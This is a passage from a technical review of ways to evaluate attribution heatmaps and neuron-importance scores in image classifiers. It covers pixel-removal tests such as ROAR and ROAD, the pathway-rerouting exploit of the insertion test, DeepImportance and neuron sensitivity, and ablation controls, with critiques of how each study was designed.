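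Replacing a region with random noise thoroughly destroys its content. Samek and colleagues chose noise because they consider a region highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated every run ten times to average out random variation. However, noise contains many sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and filters for edges and textures respond to them.

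Inpainting fills the gap with a guess based on the surrounding pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple version that sets each missing pixel to roughly the average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. This avoids hard borders, but a large gap becomes a smooth blob. The problem with a more powerful inpainting program is that it may replace a removed dog's ear with a new one.

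Altering pixels can distort a deletion curve by introducing evidence for a different class. In the toy network from the first section, the cat logit was 6.1 and the dog logit 5.0, which makes the probability of "cat" 0.75 if these are the only classes. Suppose altering some background pixels leaves the cat logit unchanged but creates a texture that raises the dog logit to 7.1. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.27, so the background pixels look highly relevant to "cat". Recording the cat logit as well as the probability would show that the evidence for "cat" had not changed.

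In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

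### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
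4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmap.

The new networks have learned that the grey pixels mean nothing, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed:

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector that ignores the network | 65.9% |
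| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.4% |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. The last two methods make 15 noisy copies of the image and compute a gradient for each. One averages the squared gradients, and the other computes the variance of the gradients.

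The three basic methods did worse than random choice on all three datasets at every level of removal, except that guided backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10%. Yet all three had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested them without retraining. The sign of the scores was part of the problem. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, made the basic methods slightly better than random.

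*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, retrained networks kept full accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods did much better. Of these four, the two with smooth maps did slightly better than the others, and a third about matched them once its maps were smoothed.

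### Objections to retraining

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. In the second case, the original network could have relied on the pixels the heatmap picked, while the retrained network learned to use others. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) interpret ROAR similarly in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, and report results both with and without retraining.

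An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining illustrates the objection. Each example has 16 inputs. Only four depend on the label, and a shared random disturbance affects all 16. The researchers ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these inputs were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone. But the original model did depend on the 12 uninformative inputs, because they reveal the shared disturbance, which a linear model can subtract from the other four. Retraining therefore correctly shows which inputs carry information about the label, but gives the wrong answer about which ones this model used.

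Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the gap. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect heatmap marks the object, so removing the top pixels leaves a grey hole on the left or on the right. The new network reads the answer off the position of the hole, accuracy stays high, and the perfect heatmap fails. They separate the two sources of information as follows:

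I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, C is the class, M is the pattern of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image. The test should measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the pattern of removed pixels. The third term cancels the second if the altered image does not reveal the pattern, but is zero when the fill is a special colour that marks every missing pixel. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps by inpainting. With this fill, they found that retraining made no significant difference to their results, and omitting it reduced computation by up to 99%. Their test, ROAD, also ranks methods more consistently whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

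ROAR and ROAD results depend on more than the information a heatmap contains about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, presented in its current form at a 2026 workshop, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heatmaps before testing them. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is that pixels chosen from blurred heatmaps are removed in clumps. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image in two ways that did not depend on the network. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, and 28.2% when they formed a randomly placed rectangle. Almost every scattered missing pixel still has a visible neighbour, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

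This casts doubt on how much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad comes from finding the right pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. If the clumps land on the object more often than a random rectangle would, clumping cannot fully explain the methods' success, but a comparison with scattered random pixels cannot separate the effect of clumping from the effect of location.

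### Rerouting through other channels

A heatmap can also score well because the class score on the altered images recovers through channels that did not support the prediction on the original photograph. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting.

To provoke it, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a method that optimises the insertion curve directly. EQO searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, adjusting each to maximise the class's logit. The heatmap is the average of the masks. EQO had by far the highest insertion scores in the study, but its maps were scattered fragments. When Zhang and McMillan gave it an all-black image and set each of the other 999 ImageNet classes as the target, it made VGG16 predict the target class 94.7% of the time and ResNet50 97.1%. A black image contains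 no evidence for any of these classes, so the optimisation must have created the patterns that the networks responded to.

Their main test looks at the channels. For each photograph, it works like this:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the unaltered photograph.
2. In the last convolutional block, with 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50, set to zero the channel whose removal lowers that probability most. Keep it at zero and look for the next one, until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. The removed channels are the ones that support the clean prediction.
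3. Compute the insertion score A of a heatmap with the network intact.
4. Compute it again with the supporting channels fixed at zero throughout, which gives A₋S.

The result is the ratio ρ = A₋S / A. If the insertion score falls from 0.60 to 0.24, ρ is 0.4, so 40% of the score remains. A ratio near 1 means that the score on the altered images hardly depended on the channels that the original prediction relied on. Zhang and McMillan choose these channels before looking at any heatmap, so they test every heatmap with the same set.

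The table gives some of the results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Heatmap | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

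The unaltered photograph, which serves as a baseline, by construction keeps at most half of its probability when the supporting channels are removed. Images altered by the established methods keep a little less than that, while EQO's altered images keep about four fifths of their score, so EQO's images depend on the supporting channels much less than the photograph does.

Removing any group of channels might do damage, so Zhang and McMillan ran a control on VGG16. For each photograph they removed the same number of channels, chosen at random, and averaged three draws. The ratio was about 0.995 across the heatmaps, and never below 0.993. The falls to around 0.4 are therefore due to which channels were removed rather than how many. The gap between EQO and the other methods persisted in all nine combinations of three VGG16 layers and three stopping points.

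A high ratio does not prove that the evidence came through entirely new channels. The procedure stops once the probability has halved, so some of the remaining channels probably also supported the original prediction, and EQO may just have activated them more strongly. The activations do suggest that EQO had an unusual effect. In VGG16's last block, the mean squared difference from the clean photograph's activations was 3.6 for EQO, against 0.6 for the closely related maps of Grad-CAM++. Even when the procedure removed enough channels to cut the probability to a quarter, EQO kept 73% of its score.

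ClipGrad, the remedy in the last row of the table, blocks any optimisation step that would push an activation further from its value on the clean photograph. Adding ClipGrad reduced ρ to the level of the established methods and cut the success rate on black images to 0.1%. It also removed much of EQO's lead in insertion, which suggests that a large part of that lead came from rerouting.

None of the established methods in the study had a high ratio, so the result is mainly a warning about the insertion test and does not discredit ordinary heatmaps. The comparison on convolutional networks did not include relevance propagation. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit only for insertion, with zero, blurred and solid-colour fills. They suggest that more realistic fills, such as the one in ROAD, might limit the exploit.

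### What a fair pixel test needs

A fair test compares the effect of altering the relevant pixels with the effect of altering an equal number of random pixels in the same way. The random pixels should also form similar clumps, for example by shifting the heatmap's selection to a random place in the image. It also helps to check that the pixel values change by a similar amount in both groups, since painting a dark region black changes very little.

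Researchers should repeat the comparison with several fills that have different faults, such as the average colour, noise and inpainting. If altering the relevant pixels has a larger effect than altering random ones with every fill, an edge or texture accidentally introduced by the fill is unlikely to explain the difference. If the result depends on the fill, the test has probably measured the network's reaction to strange images.

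The test should also check whether the network still uses the channels behind its original prediction when it classifies the altered images, with a random group of the same number of channels as a control. This check can still miss a problem. On VGG16, a looser version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

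## Do important neurons react more when relevant pixels change?

When Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels relevant to a network's decision, the activations of neurons selected by DeepImportance changed 2.4 to 4.5 times as much as those of random neurons. They take this as evidence that the method finds important neurons. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because neurons with large activations could pass the same test even if the decision hardly depended on them.

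### The experiment

The study covers five networks. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 classify MNIST digits with over 98% accuracy, a 20-layer network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 78% accuracy, and Dave-2 predicts steering angles from pictures that a camera took through a car's windscreen. For each network, the experiment goes like this:

1. Rank the neurons of the penultimate layer by cumulative relevance and keep the top 6, or the top 8 for Dave-2. Pick the same number of neurons at random.
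2. For each test image, compute the relevance of every pixel and take the pixels above the 90th percentile, which are the top 10%.
3. Set each of these pixels to 0 if its relevance is above 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. Alter no more than 10% of the image.
4. Run the network on the original and the altered image, and record the activations of both groups of neurons.
5. For each group, compute the Euclidean distance between the activations before and after.

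The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If two of the six neurons change by 3 and 4 and the others stay the same, the distance is 5. A single neuron can therefore account for most of a group's distance.

Gerasimou and colleagues set the 10% limit to keep the altered image close to the original. But on MNIST, 10% of the image is 78 pixels and a digit's ink covers about 150 on average, so the alteration can erase half a digit.

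The table gives the average distance over the whole test set and five runs, with standard deviations. The ratios follow from the averages.

| Network | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 4.0 |
| LeNet-4 | 1.09 ± 0.49 | 4.79 ± 1.35 | 4.4 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.93 ± 0.51 | 4.18 ± 1.61 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 47.22 ± 42.8 | 112.03 ± 70.3 | 2.4 |
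| Dave-2 | 1.16 ± 0.75 | 2.83 ± 1.92 | 2.4 |

The distances are only comparable within a row, because each network has its own scale of activation. On LeNet-4, the two averages differ by 2.7 times the larger standard deviation. For the CIFAR-10 network and Dave-2, the difference is smaller than the larger standard deviation, so the two sets of distances overlap a great deal. Both groups of neurons were tested on the same images, so it would help to know the share of images on which the selected group had the larger distance, but this can't be worked out from the averages.

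### A puzzle in the smallest network

The ratio for LeNet-1 is surprisingly high. The layer has only 12 feature maps, so six chosen at random should include three of the selected six on average.

This overlap limits how large the ratio can be. Any random six neurons leave another six, and the distances of the two halves add up to at least the distance of the whole layer, which is at least that of the selected six. Since either half is equally likely to be drawn, random groups must on average move at least half as far as the selected group. The ratio therefore can't exceed 2 over many draws, but the table gives 4.

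With only five runs, luck could explain this if each run used a single draw. Alternatively, the random neurons may have come only from those the ranking had left out, in which case the experiment compared the top half of the layer with the bottom half. Gerasimou and colleagues say only that the neurons were chosen at random. Whether the ranked neurons were excluded matters much less for LeNet-4, LeNet-5 and the CIFAR-10 network, where a random group would contain fewer than 0.5 of the neurons selected by the ranking on average.

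### One method for neurons and pixels

Relevance propagation selected both the neurons and the pixels. A pixel receives its relevance from the neurons it feeds, so the most relevant pixels tend to be inputs to the most relevant neurons. Altering a neuron's inputs will usually change its activation more than altering another neuron's inputs.

A network with four pixels and two neurons gives an extreme example of this. Neuron H adds up pixels 1 and 2, neuron J adds up pixels 3 and 4, and all four pixels are 1, so both neurons output 2. If the logit is 3H + J, H has a relevance of 6 and J has a relevance of 2. Pixels 1 and 2 each get a relevance of 3, and pixels 3 and 4 each get 1. The test selects H and erases pixels 1 and 2, so H falls to 0 while J stays at 2. If the logit were H + 3J, the test would select J and erase pixels 3 and 4, and J would react more.

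The selected neuron reacts more than a random one even if the output weights are random. A simple control would be to randomise the last layer of a trained LeNet, select neurons and pixels again, and repeat the measurement. If the selected neurons still change four times as much as random ones, the original ratio is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

The overlap is looser in the real experiment. DeepImportance ranks neurons over the whole training set but scores pixels separately for each test image. For some images, each of the six selected neurons may contribute little to the logit. The neurons in a fully connected layer also share most of their inputs. The circularity could therefore account for anything from a small part of the difference to most of it.

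### Large activations and large movements

Gerasimou and colleagues point out, when they explain the propagation formula, that a neuron's relevance grows with its activation. A neuron with a large activation can also drop by a larger amount. If one neuron outputs 10, another outputs 1, and the altered image reduces both by 20%, the first drops by 2 and the second by 0.2, even though they are equally sensitive in relative terms. The output of a ReLU neuron that is already at zero can't drop at all, and a random group may contain several such neurons.

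The scale of a neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary. One can multiply the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network's outputs and the neuron's relevance under the basic rule stay the same, but the neuron's reaction to any altered image becomes ten times as large. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore give different results in this test.

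Scale may not explain the whole difference, since relevance and activation differed visibly in a LeNet. Running the same test on the six neurons with the largest average activations could show how much it explains. If their activations changed as much as those of the selected six, the test would give no reason to prefer relevance over average activation.

### Random pixels and the decision

The experiment altered only relevant pixels, so it cannot distinguish neurons that react to the evidence for a decision from neurons that react to any change in the image. Gerasimou and colleagues altered random pixels in their next experiment, but there they measured coverage, not how much neurons reacted. Pixels that jump to 0 or 1 also make an image unnatural, and a network may react unusually to such images.

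A large reaction also does not mean that the decision depends on the neuron. Neuron B in the toy network reacted strongly to the darkened photograph but did not affect the cat logit.

In LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, this would be easy to check because the selected layer feeds directly into the logits. A group of neurons changes a logit by the sum of each neuron's change times its weight for that class. For example, a selected neuron that falls by 4 and has a weight of 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.4, while a random neuron that falls by only 1 but has a weight of 1 lowers it by 1. The distances in the table don't include these weights.

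These objections concern the experiment's design and don't show that the selected neurons are unimportant. In the penultimate layer, a neuron's relevance is already close to its actual contribution to the logit, and the ratios add little further evidence that the selected neurons are important.

### A stronger design

A better experiment would cross both choices, measuring selected and random neurons on images with altered relevant pixels and on images with altered random pixels. It would also divide each neuron's change by that neuron's normal spread, which is its standard deviation sⱼ over unaltered images:

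d = √( Σⱼ [(aⱼ − aⱼ′) / sⱼ]² )

Here aⱼ and aⱼ′ are the activations of neuron j before and after the alteration. If the neuron that fell from 10 to 8 has a spread of 5, and the one that fell from 1 to 0.8 has a spread of 0.5, both changes count as 0.4, because the measure does not depend on a neuron's scale.

The following distances are invented to show three possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Selected neurons, relevant pixels | Random neurons, relevant pixels | Selected neurons, random pixels | Random neurons, random pixels |
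|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two columns of numbers correspond to the original experiment, which would find a ratio of 4 in every case. In outcome 1, the selected neurons react more whether or not the pixels are relevant. In outcome 2, relevant pixels disturb all neurons twice as much as random pixels do, and the selected neurons react four times as much as other neurons to both. Outcome 3 is the only one in which the selected neurons react more to relevant pixels in particular.

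Outcome 2 also shows why researchers should choose their comparison in advance. The difference between selected and random neurons is 1.5 for relevant pixels and 0.75 for random pixels, which looks like a special reaction to relevant pixels. But the ratio is 4 for both kinds of pixels, so comparing ratios shows no special reaction.

To make the random pixels clump like the relevant ones, one can apply masks made for other images, as *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) does. Such a mask contains no meaningful information about which pixels matter in this image, but on average it should cause artefacts about as strong as those from the image's own mask. On MNIST, the mask should come from a different digit, because a mask made for one 7 fits most other 7s fairly well.

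Researchers should use one method to choose the neurons and another to choose the pixels. RISE, for example, finds relevant pixels by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how the class score changes, so the pixels it identifies don't depend on how relevance flows through particular neurons.

Testing many random groups of neurons takes little extra computation, because one forward pass on an altered image gives the activations of the whole layer, from which a program can draw thousands of groups. The share of random groups whose activations change at least as much as the selected group's is much more informative than an average over five runs.

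Dividing by the normal spread favours selective neurons that rarely activate. A neuron that outputs 10 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a spread of about 1, so if an alteration reduces its output to 0 on that one image, the change counts as 10 times the spread. A useful check is to compare each selected neuron with random neurons that have a similar average activation and are active about equally often.

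### Neurons that move with the output

Some methods use a neuron's reaction to altered images as the importance score itself. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) proposed two such scores in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*. They argued that a score from one image can be sensitive to noise, so they looked for neurons that stay important across many slightly different copies of the image.

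To make a copy, they multiply every pixel by its own random factor close to 1, drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1). They make 50 copies of each image and record the activation aᵢ of each neuron and the network's output oᵢ on every copy i. The first score, activation-output correlation, is the size of the correlation between the two:

r = |Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(oᵢ − ō)| / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)² )

Here ā and ō are averages over the copies. A neuron that outputs 1, 2 and 3 while the network outputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has a score of 1. If the neuron output 10, 20 and 30 instead, its score would still be 1, so the score avoids the DeepImportance test's problem of scale.

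But correlation also ignores the size of the effect. The score would be 1 even if the network's output rose from 0.500 to only 0.502 in equal steps. And as with the correlations that Casacuberta and colleagues used, a high score doesn't mean the neuron contributes to the output. If two neurons both detect a face, both correlate with the output, even if only one has a non-zero weight into the next layer. The thesis *Causality-driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems* criticizes correlational testing methods in general on these grounds and recommends deliberate interventions.

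With only fifty copies, high correlations can also arise by chance. In a layer of 512 neurons that varied independently and had no connection with the output, the highest correlation would typically still exceed 0.4. Because the noise multiplies the pixel values, pixels at zero stay at zero in every copy, so the copies hardly test neurons that respond to black regions.

### Neurons that hold still

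The second score, activation precision, is higher for neurons whose activations vary less across the copies. Lengerich and colleagues first discard neurons whose activations are below a threshold. For the rest, they take the reciprocal of the variance over the copies at each position in the feature map, then average over positions. The formula in the paper has plain sums where a variance needs averages. For example, values of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 have a variance of about 0.0067 and a precision of 150, while values of 2, 5 and 8 have a variance of 6 and a precision of about 0.17.

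All the copies show the same object, so a perfect network would give the same output for each one. Lengerich and colleagues therefore treat a steady neuron as one that has learned a feature that generalises. In DeepImportance's test, a large reaction is a sign of importance, whereas here it suggests that the neuron has not learned such a feature. The two tests are compatible to some extent, because a good neuron should react little to slight noise but still react when half a digit disappears. This makes a reaction score hard to interpret without knowing what changed in the image and by how much.

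Precision also depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. Making them ten times as large divides the precision by 100, so among the neurons above the threshold, those with weaker activations tend to score higher.

Lengerich and colleagues tested both scores on a VGG-16 trained to recognise whether a picture shows a person. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each of seven layers and used deconvolution, the older backward method, to trace each neuron to a patch of the image. They checked by eye whether each patch contained part of a person, and trained a small classifier on the patches alone. The table compares their two scores with two simpler ones.

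| Score | Patches showing a person, top 5 | Classifier accuracy, top 5 | Patches showing a person, top 20 | Classifier accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation precision | 96% | 94.0% | 91% | 90.1% |
| Activation-output correlation | 93% | 70.5% | 85% | 93.1% |
| Sum of activations | 92% | 73.4% | 79% | 86.2% |
| Variance of weights | 91% | 78.7% | 80% | 94.8% |

Precision did far better than the others with five patches, but with 20 patches the variance of the weights, which requires no altered images, gave the most accurate classifier. The percentages of patches showing a person come from only five test images with 35 patches each, so the gap between 96% and 93% is about five patches. The test measures whether the neurons respond to people, not whether the network uses those neurons to decide.

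During training, the overlap between the neurons selected by the two scores rose along with the network's accuracy. One score is higher for neurons whose activation changes with the output, and the other for neurons whose activation changes little. A neuron can score highly on both if its changes are tiny but in step with the output, because correlation ignores their size.

### Neuron sensitivity to adversarial changes

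The copies of Lengerich and colleagues contain random noise, whereas the neuron sensitivity of Zhang and colleagues measures reactions to adversarial perturbations. For a channel with P positions and a set of N images, it is

σ = (1/N) Σₙ (1/P) Σₚ |aₚ(xₙ) − aₚ(xₙ′)|

where xₙ is an original image, xₙ′ is its adversarial version and aₚ is the activation at position p. If a channel with four positions changes by 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.8 on one image, its sensitivity on that image is 0.3.

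The weak rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution in the first section covers all neurons in the layer. Zhang and colleagues also compared the top of the two rankings, using a similarity measure that counts the edits needed to turn one list into the other. They consider the average score of 0.554 further evidence of a connection, but it adds little, because two lists of equal length with no neuron in common would score 0.5 under the printed formula. One class scored only 0.46, so either the lists had different lengths or the actual calculation differed from the formula.

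Which neurons are most sensitive also depends on the attack, mainly in later layers. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks with ten different target classes. Mostly the same neurons reacted strongly in early layers regardless of the target, but the most sensitive neurons in later layers varied considerably between targets. A ranking of neurons from one attack may therefore be poor at predicting which neurons will react most to another attack on the same network.

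To test whether a VGG-16 depends on its sensitive neurons, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor below 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen, less sensitive neurons and averaged the results over three draws. At a factor of about 0.7, the network with damped sensitive neurons could no longer classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images properly, while the control still could. At 0.95, both did about equally well on ordinary images, but the network with damped sensitive neurons withstood attacks better.

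Damping a neuron tests its effect on the decision, so this is better evidence of importance than a distance. It still doesn't rule out an effect of scale. If sensitive neurons have larger activations, a 30% reduction removes more signal from them than from other neurons. A control with equally active but less sensitive neurons would show whether scale explains the result.

### Dividing by the size of the activation

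Zhang and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity ratio to compare layers with different scales. It is the total change in a channel divided by the channel's total activation on the original image. In their ordinary VGG-16, the average ratio for adversarial images rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that a small pixel change grows as it passes through the network. With random noise, the ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again. Early neurons can therefore react strongly to changes that affect the decision much less than adversarial changes do.

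The ratio has the opposite bias to the raw change and ranks nearly inactive channels highest. A channel that goes from 0.01 to 0.2 has a ratio of 19, while one that goes from 5 to 6 has a ratio of 0.2.

This affects Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ReLU layers amplify the attack. At one attack strength, the ratio jumped from 1.09 to 20.6 between the twelfth convolution and the ReLU after it, and it rose at the other late ReLUs too. But a ReLU can never increase the absolute difference between two activations. If an activation goes from −0.9 to 0.2, the change is 1.1 before the ReLU and only 0.2 after it. Much of the jump probably occurs because the ReLU replaces many of the original activations with zero, which shrinks the number that the ratio divides by. Dividing by a neuron's normal spread over many images would be more stable, because the spread doesn't fall to zero when the neuron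 outputs zero on one image.

### Training neurons to react less

Zhang and colleagues trained their more robust networks with a penalty for large reactions in the most sensitive 10% of neurons in the later layers. The table shows the results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. All four networks were also trained with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

| Neurons with a penalty for reacting | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
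|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| The most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| A random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |

Penalizing the random group gave worse results than no penalty, so the gain depends on which neurons the penalty covers. The gain under attack was small, at 2.2 percentage points, but it held for other attacks too. The experiment changes the reactions and then measures accuracy, so it links strong reactions to wrong decisions more directly than the DeepImportance distances link them to right ones. It supports a claim only about vulnerability to attack, because a neuron could be important for ordinary decisions and also very steady.

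### Reactions to ordinary changes

Adversarial images are rare outside the laboratory, so in *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, Huang, Bu and colleagues used everyday changes, such as shifting, rotating, blurring or brightening an image. They wanted to find misclassified images without first paying people to label every image.

The method uses a tenth of the images to find the 10% of neurons that react most. For every image, it then adds up how much these neurons change when the image changes. If three neurons change by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the image scores 0.4. People then label the images with the highest scores.

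Huang and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared the scores with the accuracy in each group. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.99, so networks made more mistakes on images that caused larger reactions. These correlations are high partly because each one compares ten group averages, which scatter much less than single images would.

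The scores were nevertheless useful for finding mistakes. For a LeNet-1 on MNIST, 81.8% of the images in the top 5% were misclassified, compared with 21.3% for a random choice and 64.7% for the best rival method. For a LeNet-5 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a rival method did better, with 60.1% compared with 52.7%. Huang and colleagues used undertrained networks to have enough mistakes to find, so the figures may differ for well-trained ones.

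In this study, a large reaction is a warning sign because the image may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight rotation is enough to change the network's answer. To show that choosing the 10% most sensitive neurons matters, one would also have to score the images with a random 10%, after dividing each neuron's change by its usual spread. Without that division, the neurons with the largest activations dominate the sum, as they can dominate the distances in the DeepImportance experiment.

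## Testing scores by disabling the neurons

A neuron can react strongly to altered pixels and still have no effect on the decision. A more direct way to test an importance score is to disable the neurons it ranks highest and see how much worse the network does:

1. Score all the neurons in a layer and rank them.
2. Disable the top k, for example by fixing their outputs at zero, and measure how far the logit or the accuracy falls.
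3. Disable k random neurons from the same layer and measure the fall again. Repeat this with many random groups.
4. Count how many of the random groups did as much damage as the top k.

Ablation can itself serve as a score, but here it checks other scores, such as relevance, gradient times activation and conductance.

### Choosing the random neurons

The random groups should be the same size as the selected group because removing more neurons usually does more damage, regardless of what those neurons do. They should also come from the same layer because a filter near the input feeds every later layer, while one near the output may affect only a few classes.

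The number of random groups matters most when a network depends on a few vital neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and only one is vital. A random group of five contains it 5% of the time, so ten random groups will all miss it about 60% of the time. Disabling random neurons then looks harmless, and a score looks good by comparison if disabling its five top-ranked neurons does some damage.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a problem of this kind in a language model. For each of 16 constructs, it disables the neurons that seem to carry the construct and compares the rise in the model's loss with the rise from disabling random groups of the same size. Later in training, a few random groups included vital neurons by chance, and the spread of the damage kept growing with more groups. With 320 random groups, the selected neurons did more damage than every random group for 2 of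 the 16 constructs early in training and for 8 at the end. Another random group would rank first out of 321 only about 0.3% of the time.

Fewer random draws can be enough when results are averaged over many images. In Zhang and McMillan's control experiment, three random groups of channels per photograph gave almost identical results, with a standard deviation below 0.0015 between draws.

As in the tests that measure reactions, a second control group of neurons with similar average activations would show whether a score measures anything beyond large activations.

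### Conductance on 100 photographs

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four scores on 5,484 filters in an Inception network. They disabled a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU always outputs zero. One of the scores, conductance, is a filter's share of the change in the predicted class's logit as the input changes from a baseline to a photograph. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, disabled them one at a time, and recorded how far the logit fell. They correlated these falls with the conductances, then repeated the procedure for the other three scores.

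Dhamdhere and colleagues also used 100 texts to compare the scores with the results of ablation in a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

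The low figures for activation are consistent with the objection that an active neuron may lower the predicted class's score. Internal influence leaves out how much the neuron's activation changed from its baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation in the text network to this omission, because the change is mostly negative there and leaving it out reverses the sign of many scores.

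The image correlations are hard to compare because each one covers a different set of filters, the ten ranked highest by the score being tested. A score could predict the damage from disabling its own top ten very well even if that top ten left out the most damaging filters in the network. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores have the right scale.

Dhamdhere and colleagues next disabled several filters together. When they disabled filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after 3.7 filters on average. Three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Disabling the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 photographs.

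This is strong evidence that conductance finds more influential filters than internal influence does. The study reports no random control and no corresponding figure for gradient times activation. Disabling ten random filters out of 5,484 would probably have changed few predictions, since disabling 20 random filters in the related Inception-v3 did not affect its accuracy.

### Filters as features for a new classifier

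The version that Dhamdhere and colleagues published at a conference in 2019 leaves out the ablation study. Its experimental evidence for conductance comes from the feature selection experiment described earlier, in which small classifiers use only the top filters. For each class, the researchers used about 30 images to choose the filters and train the classifier, and about 20 to test it.

Conductance's lead over the other scores depended on the classes. For five unrelated classes, including meerkats, toasters and cheeseburgers, five filters chosen by conductance gave 88% accuracy, while five chosen by gradient times activation gave 68%. For five kinds of water vessel, the accuracies were 49% and 33%. With 15 filters, internal influence beat conductance on the vessels, 72% to 71%.

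The published version adds a similar experiment on text. The network sorts 566 test questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a date. With five filters, conductance reached 87%, internal influence 81%, gradient times activation 73% and activation 54%. With 20 filters, all four were between 91% and 94%, so the choice of score hardly mattered, and 20 random filters might have done nearly as well.

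Internal influence ranked second in feature selection with five filters, although its scores had correlated negatively with the effects of ablation in a text network of nearly the same design. Feature selection therefore can't replace ablation as a test of a score.

### Why removing one filter at a time favours gradient times activation

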